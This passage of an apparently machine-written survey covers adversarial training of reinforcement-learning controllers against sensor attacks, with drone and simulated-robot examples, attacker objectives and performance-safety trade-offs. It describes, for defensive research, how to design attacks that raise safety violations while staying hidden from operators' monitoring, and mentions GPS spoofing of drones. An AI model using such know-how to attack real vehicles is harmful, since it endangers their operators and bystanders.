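# Multi-objective adversarial training of reinforcement-learning controllers against sensor attacks

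## Learned controllers, sensor attacks and adversarial training

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, such as how hard to drive each motor of a drone or how far to open a valve. Engineers traditionally derive the rule for choosing commands from a mathematical model of the machine. In reinforcement learning, a computer instead finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts the rule to raise the total score. The finished rule, called a policy, is normally a neural network. Because the policy acts on sensor readings, anyone who can falsify them can influence its actions.

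Adversarial training is the most widely used defence, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), which lists driving, robotics, network security and power grids among the intended uses. A simulated opponent falsifies the sensor readings during training, and the controller must learn to score well despite the false data. A controller trained this way may perform worse when nobody attacks, or it may keep its score up under attack while breaching a safety limit. Multi-objective adversarial training covers methods that treat normal performance, performance under attack and safety as separate goals and balance them deliberately. These methods differ considerably in the opponent's objective and in how they strike the balance.

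### A drone as the running case

Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained controllers to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a given point. The state s consists of twelve numbers that give the drone's actual position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation. The controller observes s only indirectly, through a reading from a satellite (GPS) receiver for position, a gyroscope for orientation, an accelerometer for motion and a few other sensors. It uses this reading to compute an action a, here a position and attitude command for the next instant. The notation π(a|s) stands for the probability that the controller π picks action a when the reading is s.

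After every step the simulator pays out a reward. Up to the choice of letters, Dash and colleagues use

rₜ = G·exp(−λ‖pₜ − gₜ‖) − w₁‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ − w₂θₜ − w₃‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

where p is the drone's position, g the goal and θ the total tilt. The first term climbs steeply as the drone nears the goal. The rest subtract something for large jumps in position, for tilting and for abrupt changes of command, with weights w that the designer picks. The return is the sum of the rewards over a flight, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Learning means raising the expected return.

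Many algorithms for continuous control also train a critic, a second network that estimates Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, credit the critic with making learning efficient and stable, because the algorithm can improve the controller using learned estimates instead of relying only on the outcomes of whole runs.

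Without an attack, an undefended controller reached a return of about 2,200 after 500,000 training steps, matching the more elaborate controllers in the same study. When Dash and colleagues made the reported GPS position drift away from the true one, the undefended controller crashed in every run.

### What counts as a sensor attack

A sensor attack changes the reading but not the state itself. If an attack shifts a drone's reported position five metres east, the drone doesn't move until the controller responds. Schott and colleagues base their classification on this distinction. A false reading affects the rest of a flight only if it changes the controller's decision, whereas an attack on the dynamics changes where the machine ends up whatever the controller decides. Dynamics attacks include applying outside forces and altering a command on its way to the motors, so that a car steers at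 a slightly different angle from the one the controller chose.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a 2017 method, trains against an opponent that acts directly on the environment. However, Dash and colleagues use RARL as their adversarially trained comparison for sensor attacks, so a method's name alone does not show what its opponent could alter.

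Tampering with rewards corrupts the learning process. Schott and colleagues leave it out of their survey because a finished controller no longer uses the reward. Other surveys have a wider scope. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model.

Like a sensor attack, ordinary sensor noise leaves the state untouched, but noise is random, while an attacker picks the error that does the most harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured the difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A standard controller earned an average return of 3,168 undisturbed and 2,915 under random errors, so a test with random noise alone would have made it look robust. Under the strongest attack they tried,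 with the same maximum error size, its average return fell to 734.

Sensor attacks can require little access to the vehicle. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who has no access to the vehicle's software or settings and can only change its surroundings or interfere with the signals its sensors pick up. Attackers can fake GPS signals because the signals lack authentication, and the false position then passes from the estimate of the vehicle's state into its planning and on to the motors. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) reports that sound waves can also disturb a drone's sensors. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reviews experiments showing that attackers can also target the wiring between sensor and controller. It reports that taking full control of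 a drone by spoofing its sensors is hard because the attacker has to adjust the false signal in real time. Xu and colleagues exclude jamming, which only blocks a signal, because it gives the attacker little precision and is easy to notice.

Attackers differ in what they know about the controller as well as in what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the controller's network and can compute which small change to the sensor reading would shift the network's output most. A black-box attacker has to infer weaknesses from the controller's behaviour or develop the attack on a substitute controller.

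### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, the discount factor γ and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which say how likely each next state s′ is, given the present state and action. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues added an attacker ν and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. One step goes as follows:

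1. The machine is in the true state s. The attacker replaces the reading with ν(s), which has to lie in a permitted set B(s).
2. The controller draws its action from π(a|ν(s)).
3. The machine moves to a next state drawn from p(s′|s,a) and earns R(s,a,s′). Both depend on the true s.

In their experiments, B(s) contains every reading ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε, so the attacker may shift all components of the reading at once, each by up to the attack budget ε. For the simulated robots, ε applies on a normalised scale, so Hopper's budget of 0.075 is not in units of distance or angle.

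Two older models partly describe sensor attacks. A partially observable Markov decision process hides the true state from the controller, but it draws sensor readings from fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent an attacker who always chooses the worst-case reading. A robust Markov decision process does include a worst case, but over the transition probabilities, so it suits uncertainty about mass or friction better than false sensor readings.

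For a fixed controller, the worst attack is a well-defined object. The return V(s) that the controller can still expect from state s under that attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a)·[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

and starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the answer. Finding the best controller is harder. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the best ordinary controller earns nothing once the attacker swaps the readings of two states, while a controller that acts at random is unaffected and still earns something. They use the same example to prove that a best memoryless controller need not exist, since sometimes none is best in every state at once and a gain in one state costs return in another. Training algorithms get round this by scoring a controller on its average over starting states, which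 leaves a single number to maximise.

They also show that the loss from the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause. This bound is a reason to train controllers whose actions vary smoothly with the reading, but it is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 20,000 times the largest single reward. No two returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about one per cent.

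For the drone, the model makes a pessimistic assumption about the attacker's knowledge, because ν depends on the true state, which a spoofer on the ground may not know exactly. But the model may underestimate the size of attacks. The GPS attacks of Dash and colleagues shift the position by 1 to 20 metres, and a small ε around the true state would not contain them.

### Adversarial training as a max-min problem

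*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes the aim of robust learning as the best performance under the worst possible readings. In symbols:

max over π of min over ν of E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with aₜ drawn from π(·|ν(sₜ)) and ν(s) in B(s) for every s

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the controller π, and adversarial training looks for the controller that makes it as high as possible. Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for a neural network flying a drone, so a training attacker stands in for it. One round of training then goes roughly like this:

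1. The simulator starts a flight. Suppose the drone is hovering exactly at its goal.
2. The training attacker picks a change to the reading, and the program trims the change to fit the budget. The reading now puts the drone a metre east of the goal.
3. The controller responds to the reading with a command to move west.
4. The simulator applies the command to the true state. The drone leaves its goal, and the reward falls.
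5. After a batch of such steps the learning algorithm adjusts the controller, and the critic if there is one, to raise the return on these attacked flights.
6. The program updates the training attacker against the adjusted controller, and the next round begins.

Methods differ most in step 6. Some use the critic to recompute the harmful change at every step, while Zhang and colleagues in 2021 trained both the attacker and the controller by reinforcement learning, alternating between them. Schott and colleagues give the attacker a separate objective, which need not be the lowest return. It might be to push the controller's actions as far as possible from its normal ones.

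A controller hardened this way has met only the attacks its training attacker produced. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the RARL controller completed between 78% and 92% of missions against attacks on five sensors, with no crashes. When they trained it only on GPS attacks and then attacked the gyroscope, it completed no missions and crashed in 60% of runs. The exact figures deserve some caution because Dash and colleagues were arguing for a rival method and tested one vehicle in one simulator, but the drop is too large for these limitations to explain.

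### Origins

The max-min idea is older than deep learning and comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for the worst plausible version of a system. Its use against false readings dates from 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, February 2017) showed that changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the scores of controllers trained to play Atari video games by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, May 2017) reported preliminary results in which retraining a controller for the game Pong on attacked images made it more resistant to the same kind of attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, although the goal was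 resistance to changes in mass and friction.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the formal model in 2020, they also retested these early defences, which trained controllers on attacked readings, and found that they often made controllers worse. On Hopper, attacking half of the training steps cut the controller's return from 3,168 to 174 when it was tested without an attack. This was probably due in part to a poor training attacker, which searched for readings that the critic rated as bad situations instead of readings that would make the controller act badly.

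### The objectives that compete

Two quantities that recur in this literature are natural return and worst-case return. Natural return is the controller's return without an attack. Worst-case return is its return under the most damaging attack within the budget, which experiments can only approximate with the most damaging attack tried.

Safety cost counts violations of a limit, separately from reward. The drone's reward formula only subtracts points for tilting, so a fast enough approach to the goal can offset the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, instead use a constrained decision process, in which the controller maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below κ. They use separate critics for reward and cost. They argue that cost should take priority, since arriving late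 is much less serious for a car than hitting something.

The fourth quantity is stability, the system's tendency to return to its target after a disturbance. A penalty on tilt encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. Control theory has stricter tools, such as Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that must keep decreasing, and the L2 gain, which bounds how much the system can amplify a disturbance.

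A designer can fold several of these into one number. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, has a parameter α that acts as a weight: below 0.5 the worst case counts for more than normal performance, and above 0.5 for less. Comparing controllers without choosing a weight first requires Pareto dominance, which Thakar and colleagues define for lists of returns. A list v dominates a list u if

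vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every objective i, and vⱼ > uⱼ for at least one objective j

with costs entering as negative numbers so that higher is always better. A controller is Pareto optimal if no other controller's results dominate its own, and the results of all such controllers make up the Pareto front.

On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tested the standard controller, the attack-trained controller and two controllers trained with a smoothness penalty, a term that punishes large changes of action within B(s). For one of these two, the program looks for the largest change with a noisy gradient search, and for the other it computes an upper limit on that change.

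| Hopper controller | Natural return | Return under strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,168 | 734 |
| Trained with half the steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| Smoothness penalty, gradient search | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Smoothness penalty, upper limit | 3,704 | 1,224 |

Both penalised controllers dominate the standard one, which dominates the attack-trained one. Neither penalised controller dominates the other, because the upper-limit version has a higher natural return and the gradient-search version has a higher return under attack. The penalised controllers' advantage over the standard one under attack persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times. The ordering of the two penalised controllers is less certain, because the gradient-search version's natural return varied between runs of the robot by more than the gap between the two controllers.

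## Why performance, stability and resistance to attack conflict

On Hopper, two of the trained controllers beat the standard one both with and without an attack, so resistance to attack does not always reduce performance. For a system with a single variable, we can work out by hand when it does.

### Speed against exposure

Let x be a drone's distance east of its goal, and let it change at every step according to

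x′ = a·x + u

where u is the controller's command and a describes what x does when left alone. With a = 0.8 the distance shrinks by a fifth per step without any help, and with a = 1.2 it grows by a fifth. The controller consists of one number, the gain k. It multiplies the reading by k and pushes in the opposite direction. An attacker adds an error δ to the reading, no larger than the attack budget ε, so u = −k(x + δ) and

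x′ = (a − k)·x − k·δ

Without an attack, each step multiplies the distance by |a − k|, the contraction factor. The system is stable if this factor is below 1, and a smaller factor means a faster return to the goal. Under attack, each step also adds a push of up to kε. The attacker does the most damage by always using the full budget, with whichever sign drives x away from the goal. The distance then settles where the push cancels the shrinkage, at

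kε / (1 − |a − k|)

Suppose a = 0.8, k = 0.4 and ε is one metre. The drone starts at its goal, but the sensor reading is always one metre too far west, so the controller pushes the drone 0.4 metres east. At the next step, contraction reduces that 0.4 to 0.16 and the false reading adds another 0.4, leaving the drone 0.56 metres from its goal. The distance then grows to 0.62 metres and levels off at 0.67.

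| Gain k (a = 0.8) | Contraction factor without attack | Lasting error under attack | Sum of the two, with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5ε | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67ε | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8ε | 0.8 |

Faster control increases exposure to sensor attacks because the gain multiplies the false part of the reading along with the true part. Gains above 0.8 overshoot the goal, which makes control slower and exposure greater. For example, at k = 1 the factor is 0.2 and the lasting error is 1.25ε.

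At k = 0.4, random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε leave a root-mean-square distance of only about 0.25ε.

### Ignoring the sensor is not stability

With a = 0.8, a controller that doesn't use its sensor (k = 0) is immune to sensor attacks, and the drone still drifts home. With a = 1.2, the controller is still immune, but a drone that starts one metre from home is 38 metres away after 20 steps. Stability now requires a gain k between 0.2 and 2.2.

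Within that range, increasing the gain at first improves performance, stability and resistance to attack. At k = 0.3, the contraction factor is 0.9 and the lasting error is 3ε. At k = 0.7 they are 0.5 and 1.4ε, and at k = 1.2 they are 0 and 1.2ε. A weak controller barely overcomes the system's own growth, so the effect of each false reading lingers and the next one adds to it.

No controller can guarantee that the drone ends up less than 1.2ε from its goal here. When the reading is 0, the true x may be ε or −ε, and the controller has to issue the same command in both cases. Whatever the command, the drone ends up at least 1.2ε from its goal in one of them.

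A smoothness penalty on changes of action makes sense only alongside a reward that keeps the controller doing its job. In the example, a false reading can change the command by at most kε. Cutting the gain k from 1.2 to 0.3 reduces that maximum by three quarters but raises the lasting error from 1.2ε to 3ε. Zhang and colleagues' bound limits only the gap between a controller's return with and without an attack. At k = 0 that gap is zero because the controller fails equally in both cases. A penalty with too much weight could destabilise a system that needs constant correction.

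### Picking a compromise

For a = 0.8, the gains from 0 to 0.8 form the Pareto front among controllers of this kind. The lasting error, in units of ε, is 1 − 0.2/(1 − c), where c is the contraction factor. Plotted against c, the error curve bulges towards the worst corner of the graph, where both are high, so any weighted sum of the two is lowest at one of the extremes rather than at a compromise.

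The last column of the table gives the equal-weight sum. Both ends have a sum of 0.8, and everything between them is higher. Unequal weights favour k = 0.8 if speed counts for more and k = 0 if resistance does, but no choice of weights selects k = 0.4. A designer who instead limits the lasting error to at most 0.67ε and asks for the fastest controller within that limit gets k = 0.4.

Another way to use the two ends is to toss a coin before each run and fly with k = 0 or k = 0.8 accordingly. The average contraction factor is 0.4, the same as for k = 0.4, and the average lasting error is only 0.4ε. But half of the runs have a lasting error of 0.8ε and break the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to each run or to the average. The constrained decision process described earlier caps expected cost, so a controller can satisfy the cap even if half of its runs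 exceed it. The coin toss also matches the speed of k = 0.4 only on the first step. After two steps it leaves 32% of the starting distance on average, compared with 16% for k = 0.4.

The bulge in the front depends on how the designer measures performance. If the measure is the sum of squared distances over an unattacked run starting from x = 1, the front bends the other way. Minimizing a weighted sum that counts the lasting error double then gives a gain of about 0.42. So even with the same machine and attacker, whether a weighted sum yields a good compromise or none at all can depend on how the task is formulated.

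### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Part of the conflict at a = 0.8 comes from using a fixed gain. Suppose the controller instead ignores any reading within ε of the goal, and subtracts ε from the size of larger readings before applying a gain of 0.8. The reading is never off by more than ε, so the reduced reading never exceeds the true distance, and the controller cannot push the drone past its goal. Whatever the attacker does, the distance is at most 1.6ε after one step and then shrinks by at least a fifth per step, approaching zero.

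Without an attack, this rule brings a distant drone to within 0.8ε of its target in a single step. It is slower than k = 0.8 only on the last stretch, where it lets the drone drift to the target instead of bringing it there in one step. A neural network can represent such a rule, so a trade-off measured on simple controllers may overstate the trade-off for a learned controller. With a = 1.2, no rule can avoid the conflict in this way, because the limit of 1.2ε applies to every controller.

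A related conflict exists without any attacker. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that accuracy trades off against robustness in controllers that estimate the state from a high-dimensional sensor, such as a camera, using a mapping learned from limited data. Estimators tuned for the smallest mean squared error tend to do poorly when the sensor's statistics differ from those in the training data. Larger and more varied training data makes them robust but limits their accuracy in normal conditions.

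In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, no memoryless controller is best in every state under deliberate attack. Only action 2 is rewarded in state 1, and only action 1 is rewarded in states 2 and 3. Each reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so rewards at every step add up to a discounted total of 100. The attacker may report any state as any other. Under the worst attack, a controller that always chooses action 1 gets a total of 0 starting from state 1 and 100 starting from either of the others, while a controller that tosses a coin at every step gets an expected total of 50 from each state.

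To be best in every state, a controller would have to match the 100 from states 2 and 3 under every attack. The attacker can show it any reading in those states, so it would have to choose action 1 whatever the reading. It would then earn nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. The coin toss earns more on average only if more than half of the runs start in state 1.

The example is extreme because the attacker can replace the readings freely, so they carry no information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of an optimal controller probably does not suit this problem and suggest either a different definition or controllers that use the history of readings.

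### Attacks that never change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reached a much more favourable result by adding an assumption. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They assume that no permitted false reading changes which action has the highest Q*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, built the assumption into the model itself, which they call the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process. Its attacker can choose only from

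B*(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(ŝ,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a) }

where argmax stands for the action, or actions, with the highest value.

In this model, there is always a controller that performs best against the strongest attacker in every state, and it is the ordinary optimal controller. This controller picks the best action for whatever reading it receives, and by assumption that action is also best for the true state, so its worst-case return equals its natural return. No controller can do better, because a worst-case return cannot exceed the highest possible natural return. This result is consistent with the three-state example, which does not meet the assumption because swapping the readings of states 1 and 2 changes the best action.

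This depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of actions, it can fail only in states within ε of a state where actions tie or Q* jumps. They estimate the share of such states at roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of components in the state, so the share is very small when ε is small.

That estimate holds when ties occur only at isolated points, and it looks too optimistic for most control tasks. In two or more dimensions, a whole boundary of ties separates the region where "left" is best from the region where "right" is best, and the share of states within ε of that boundary is proportional to ε itself. Controllers also tend to hold a system near such boundaries. For example, a drone hovering at its goal is at the point where the best command switches from west to east.

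In the one-variable system, the assumption fails at every x. For a = 0.8, the fastest controller's command is −0.8x, so each x has a different best command and B*(x) contains only x. The alignment result therefore holds only against an attacker who cannot alter the reading. Against an attacker with budget ε, the fastest controller has a lasting error of 0.8ε, and slower controllers have a smaller error.

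The assumption holds at some positions if commands are coarse enough. With ε = 0.1 and commands in steps of 1, the best command stays the same over intervals of x that are 1.25 long, so an attack can change it at 16% of positions. With steps of 0.1, an attack can change it at every position. The assumption is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. When a = 1.2, it also fails completely, yet k = 1.2 is both the fastest gain and the least exposed.

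Both papers restrict their theory to finite sets of actions. The proof that exceptions are rare needs this restriction because each rival action has some distance within which it cannot overtake the best one, and the smallest of finitely many positive distances is still positive. With a continuous range of actions, there may be no positive distance that works for all of them. The 2025 paper still cites continuous control as a favourable case, because physical laws tend to make Q* smooth. It tests its training method on four simulated robots with continuous actions, and in those tests the attacker may use any reading within ε, even if the best action changes.

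The robot results are mixed evidence for alignment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one version of the method scored 5,053 without an attack and 4,860 under the worst of six attacks, which is close to what the theory predicts for its restricted attacker. On Hopper, the same version's score fell from 3,711 without an attack to 1,652 under the worst one. This drop could come from a failure of the assumption or from imperfect training, and these tests don't show which.

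The assumption is much more plausible for video games, where the sensor reading is an image and the attacker can change each pixel only by a barely visible amount. Altering every pixel of a Pong screen by 1/255 does not move the ball, so the best action stays the same. But ordinary training does not produce robust controllers for these games, as it should if the policy that is optimal without attacks is already robust.

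Li and colleagues trace this to standard algorithms keeping only the critic's average error small. In a constructed example, a critic with an arbitrarily small average error is wrong in tiny regions of the state space. An unattacked controller almost never enters these regions, but they are spread so densely that almost every state has one within the attacker's reach. Keeping the critic's largest error small prevents this.

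On the game RoadRunner, a controller trained on average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under one. A controller trained on an approximation of the largest error scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under one, so performance and resistance to attack conflict little or not at all in this game at the attack budget tested. Most of the improvement under attack comes from another part of the second method, a search for the most harmful reading near each training sample. A variant that kept this search but averaged the error over samples still scored 36,760 under attack.

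In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues accept the alignment result for continuous control and attribute much of the trade-off seen in practice to the dynamics of training against the strongest attacker.

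## What the training attacker is told to seek

How strong an attacker is depends on what it is supposed to achieve. An attack that slows a car to a crawl can greatly reduce reward without causing any collisions. The attacker's aim matters for training because a controller only gets practice against the kind of harm that its training attacker causes. The main aims in the literature are the largest change in the controller's action, the lowest return, the highest safety cost and, surprisingly, the highest reward.

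### The largest change in action

The simplest aim ignores consequences. In the maximal action difference attack (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attacker reports

ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|ŝ) ‖ π(·|s))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A program can search for this reading using the controller's network alone, without a critic or any knowledge of the reward.

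But a large change in action is not necessarily harmful. For example, if the one-variable drone with a = 0.8 and k = 0.4 is one metre east of its goal and is not attacked, the next step brings it to 0.4 metres from the goal. With an attack budget of one metre, errors of +1 and −1 metre change the command by the same amount, so they score equally under MAD. The error of −1 leaves the drone 0.8 metres from its goal. The error of +1 makes the controller push harder, and the drone lands exactly on the goal.

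MAD is also a poor test of controllers whose training penalised changes of action. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A controller trained with a smoothness penalty had a return of 4,292 without an attack. An attacker trained to minimise the return reduced it to 2,511, but the return under MAD was 4,662, so MAD alone would have suggested that the controller was immune.

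### The lowest return

That attacker is part of a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). While the controller is held fixed, finding the worst attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. At each step, the attacker observes the true state s, chooses a false reading as its action, and receives the reward −rₜ, the negative of the controller's reward. A standard learning algorithm trains the neural network that chooses the reading.

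Because the attacker learns from whole runs, it can choose a false reading that does no immediate harm but makes the robot fall over later. Unlike MAD, it does not need access to the controller's network. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, MAD cut an undefended controller's return from 7,117 to 1,836, while the learned attacker cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. Most learned attackers aim to reduce the controller's return, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) applies learned attackers to wind farms.

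ATLA trains the attacker and the controller in turn. While the attacker is fixed, the controller faces a partially observable problem, since the same reading can come from several true states. Earlier readings help tell these states apart. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the attacker may report any neighbouring cell as the current one. Under attack, the best memoryless controller for the unattacked grid repeatedly runs into a trap. A controller with eight memory states reaches the goal almost as well as if there were no attack.

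They therefore also tried ATLA with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. For each method they trained 21 controllers and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that controller's average return under the worst of six types of attack.

| Controller | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
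| Smoothness penalty only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Zhang and colleagues write that plain ATLA beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures show the opposite. A learned attacker alone is therefore not clearly better than a penalty that ignores reward. Training with the attacker alone did worst on Ant, whose readings have 111 components, which gives the attacker far more changes to explore. Combining ATLA with the penalty did best on all four robots, though on Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing to ATLA with memory. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of the combination by distinguishing two weaknesses. A network can overreact to tiny changes in its input, and a strategy can be fragile even when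 the network is not.

### Raising the cost or raising the reward

An attack can lower a controller's return without making it less safe. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car to run fast between two boundaries, with a cost of 1 for each step outside the boundaries and for each step above a speed limit. An attack that minimised reward lowered the car's return from 561 to 497 and its cost to zero. The attack slowed the car down, so training against it would give the controller no practice at staying under the speed limit.

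They proposed two attackers for this setting. The maximum-cost attacker (MC) and the maximum-reward attacker (MR) use the separate critics for cost and reward:

MC: ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of E[Q_c(s,a)], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

MR: ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of E[Q_r(s,a)], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

The controller chooses its action from the false reading ŝ, but the critic evaluates that action in the true state s. This avoids the mistake of early training attackers, which searched for readings that looked like bad situations.

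MR can push a safe controller over its cost limit κ by raising its reward, even though training also aims for a higher reward. Among all controllers with an expected cost of at most κ, take the one with the highest return. Any controller with a higher return must have an expected cost above κ, since otherwise it would have been the best one itself. Liu and colleagues call such controllers "tempting". A controller under attack behaves like a different controller, so if the attack raises the best safe controller's return at all, the attacked controller is a tempting one and exceeds the limit.

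They also prove that when unsafe behaviour earns more reward, the best safe controller has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, κ. Suppose κ is 5, a safe controller has a cost of 3 and a return of 500, and a tempting one has a cost of 13 and a return of 600. Using the tempting controller in one run out of five gives an average cost of 5 and a return of 520, so the first controller was not the best safe one. The same kind of mixing improves any safe controller whose expected cost is below κ. Because the best safe controller is already at the limit, any attack that adds cost pushes it over.

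This second result holds only if the controller can choose at random between strategies at the start of a run. It also describes an ideal optimum, which the controllers that Liu and colleagues attacked had not reached. Their cost limit was 5, and the car's average cost was 0.16. A more direct explanation for the car's vulnerability is that it can drive just below the speed limit at almost no cost, so a small push takes it over the limit at nearly every step.

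The table shows return and cost for their undefended controllers. In the circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The attack budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and Ant.

| Task | No attack | MAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.16 | 501 / 0.04 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 351 / 48 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
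| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 692 / 7.1 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 265 / 42 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 178 / 4.9 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

On Car-Run, both new attackers caused nearly one violation per step in runs of 200 steps, while the return rose by 11%, so an operator monitoring only task performance would have seen an improvement. MAD reduced the return there without raising the cost, and even random errors did more damage to safety, with a cost of 17. On three of the six tasks, MAD left the average cost below the limit of 5.

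MAD is weak partly because it changes the action even far from any hazard, where doing so achieves little. Liu and colleagues tried restricting the attack to states that the cost critic rated as risky, which raised the cost on Car-Circle from 4.9 to 22 but lowered it on Drone-Run from 48 to 1.8.

Drone-Circle is an exception to the general pattern. MAD caused the highest cost of the three, and MR, which should raise the reward, cut it from 707 to 122. With an exact critic and a perfect search, MR could not lower the expected discounted return, because it can always leave the reading unchanged. The drop suggests that the critic was wrong or the search failed. Liu and colleagues say that the attacks depend heavily on the quality of the learned critics. Critic quality may also explain why MR often caused more violations than MC, which targets them directly, since a cost that is zero until something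 goes wrong gives a critic little to learn from.

A controller may withstand MC in a test only because the attack's cost critic was bad. Also testing against MR partly checks for this, because MR relies on a different critic. Liu and colleagues also trained controllers against each attacker, which greatly reduced violations under attack.

### Several aims in one attacker

Real attackers may want to do harm without being noticed. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the return. They set no upper limit on the return because operators tend to set an alarm for a car that arrives late, but rarely for one that arrives early.

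*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with teams of controllers, allows a small loss of return. Its attacker maximises the increase in safety cost subject to

R(no attack) − R(attack) ≤ η

where R is the team's return and η is the largest loss that would escape notice. Separate limits apply to the attack itself. A defender can set η from the alarm threshold of the actual monitoring system.

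Keeping the return up does not make a reading believable. If a drone's GPS position jumps 20 metres between two readings, a simple check against its speed exposes the attack. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack that handles this with a weighted penalty. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

E[Q(o,a)] + λ·D(o + δ, ô), with a drawn from π(·|o + δ)

where o is the true reading, usually a camera image in this case, and ô is a plausible reading, for example one that a learned model of the machine's motion predicts. D measures the visible difference between the two, and λ sets how much plausibility counts against harm. (The formula printed in *CIVA* has a minus sign before the first term, which would make the attacker help the controller, contrary to the accompanying description.)

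With such a penalty, the controller trains mostly on attacks that a plausibility check would miss. It gets less practice against crude attacks, so the penalty makes sense only if the finished machine has such a check. The weight λ is also harder to choose than η because it sets the trade-off between a return and a distance between images.

Mixing two harmful objectives, MC and MR, has shown less benefit. Liu and colleagues tried ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. On Car-Circle, all three mixtures gave a cost between 75 and 85, well above pure MC but slightly below pure MR. They found no ratio reliably best.

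### Attacking readings and actions together

An attacker who can falsify a sensor may also be able to interfere with the commands that go to the motors. Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers against an attacker that does both. Up to the choice of letters, the false reading and the altered action are

ŝ = s·(1 + βv) and ã = a + β′w

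The attacker picks v and w between −1 and 1, and the designer sets the strengths β and β′. The attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's, as in ATLA.

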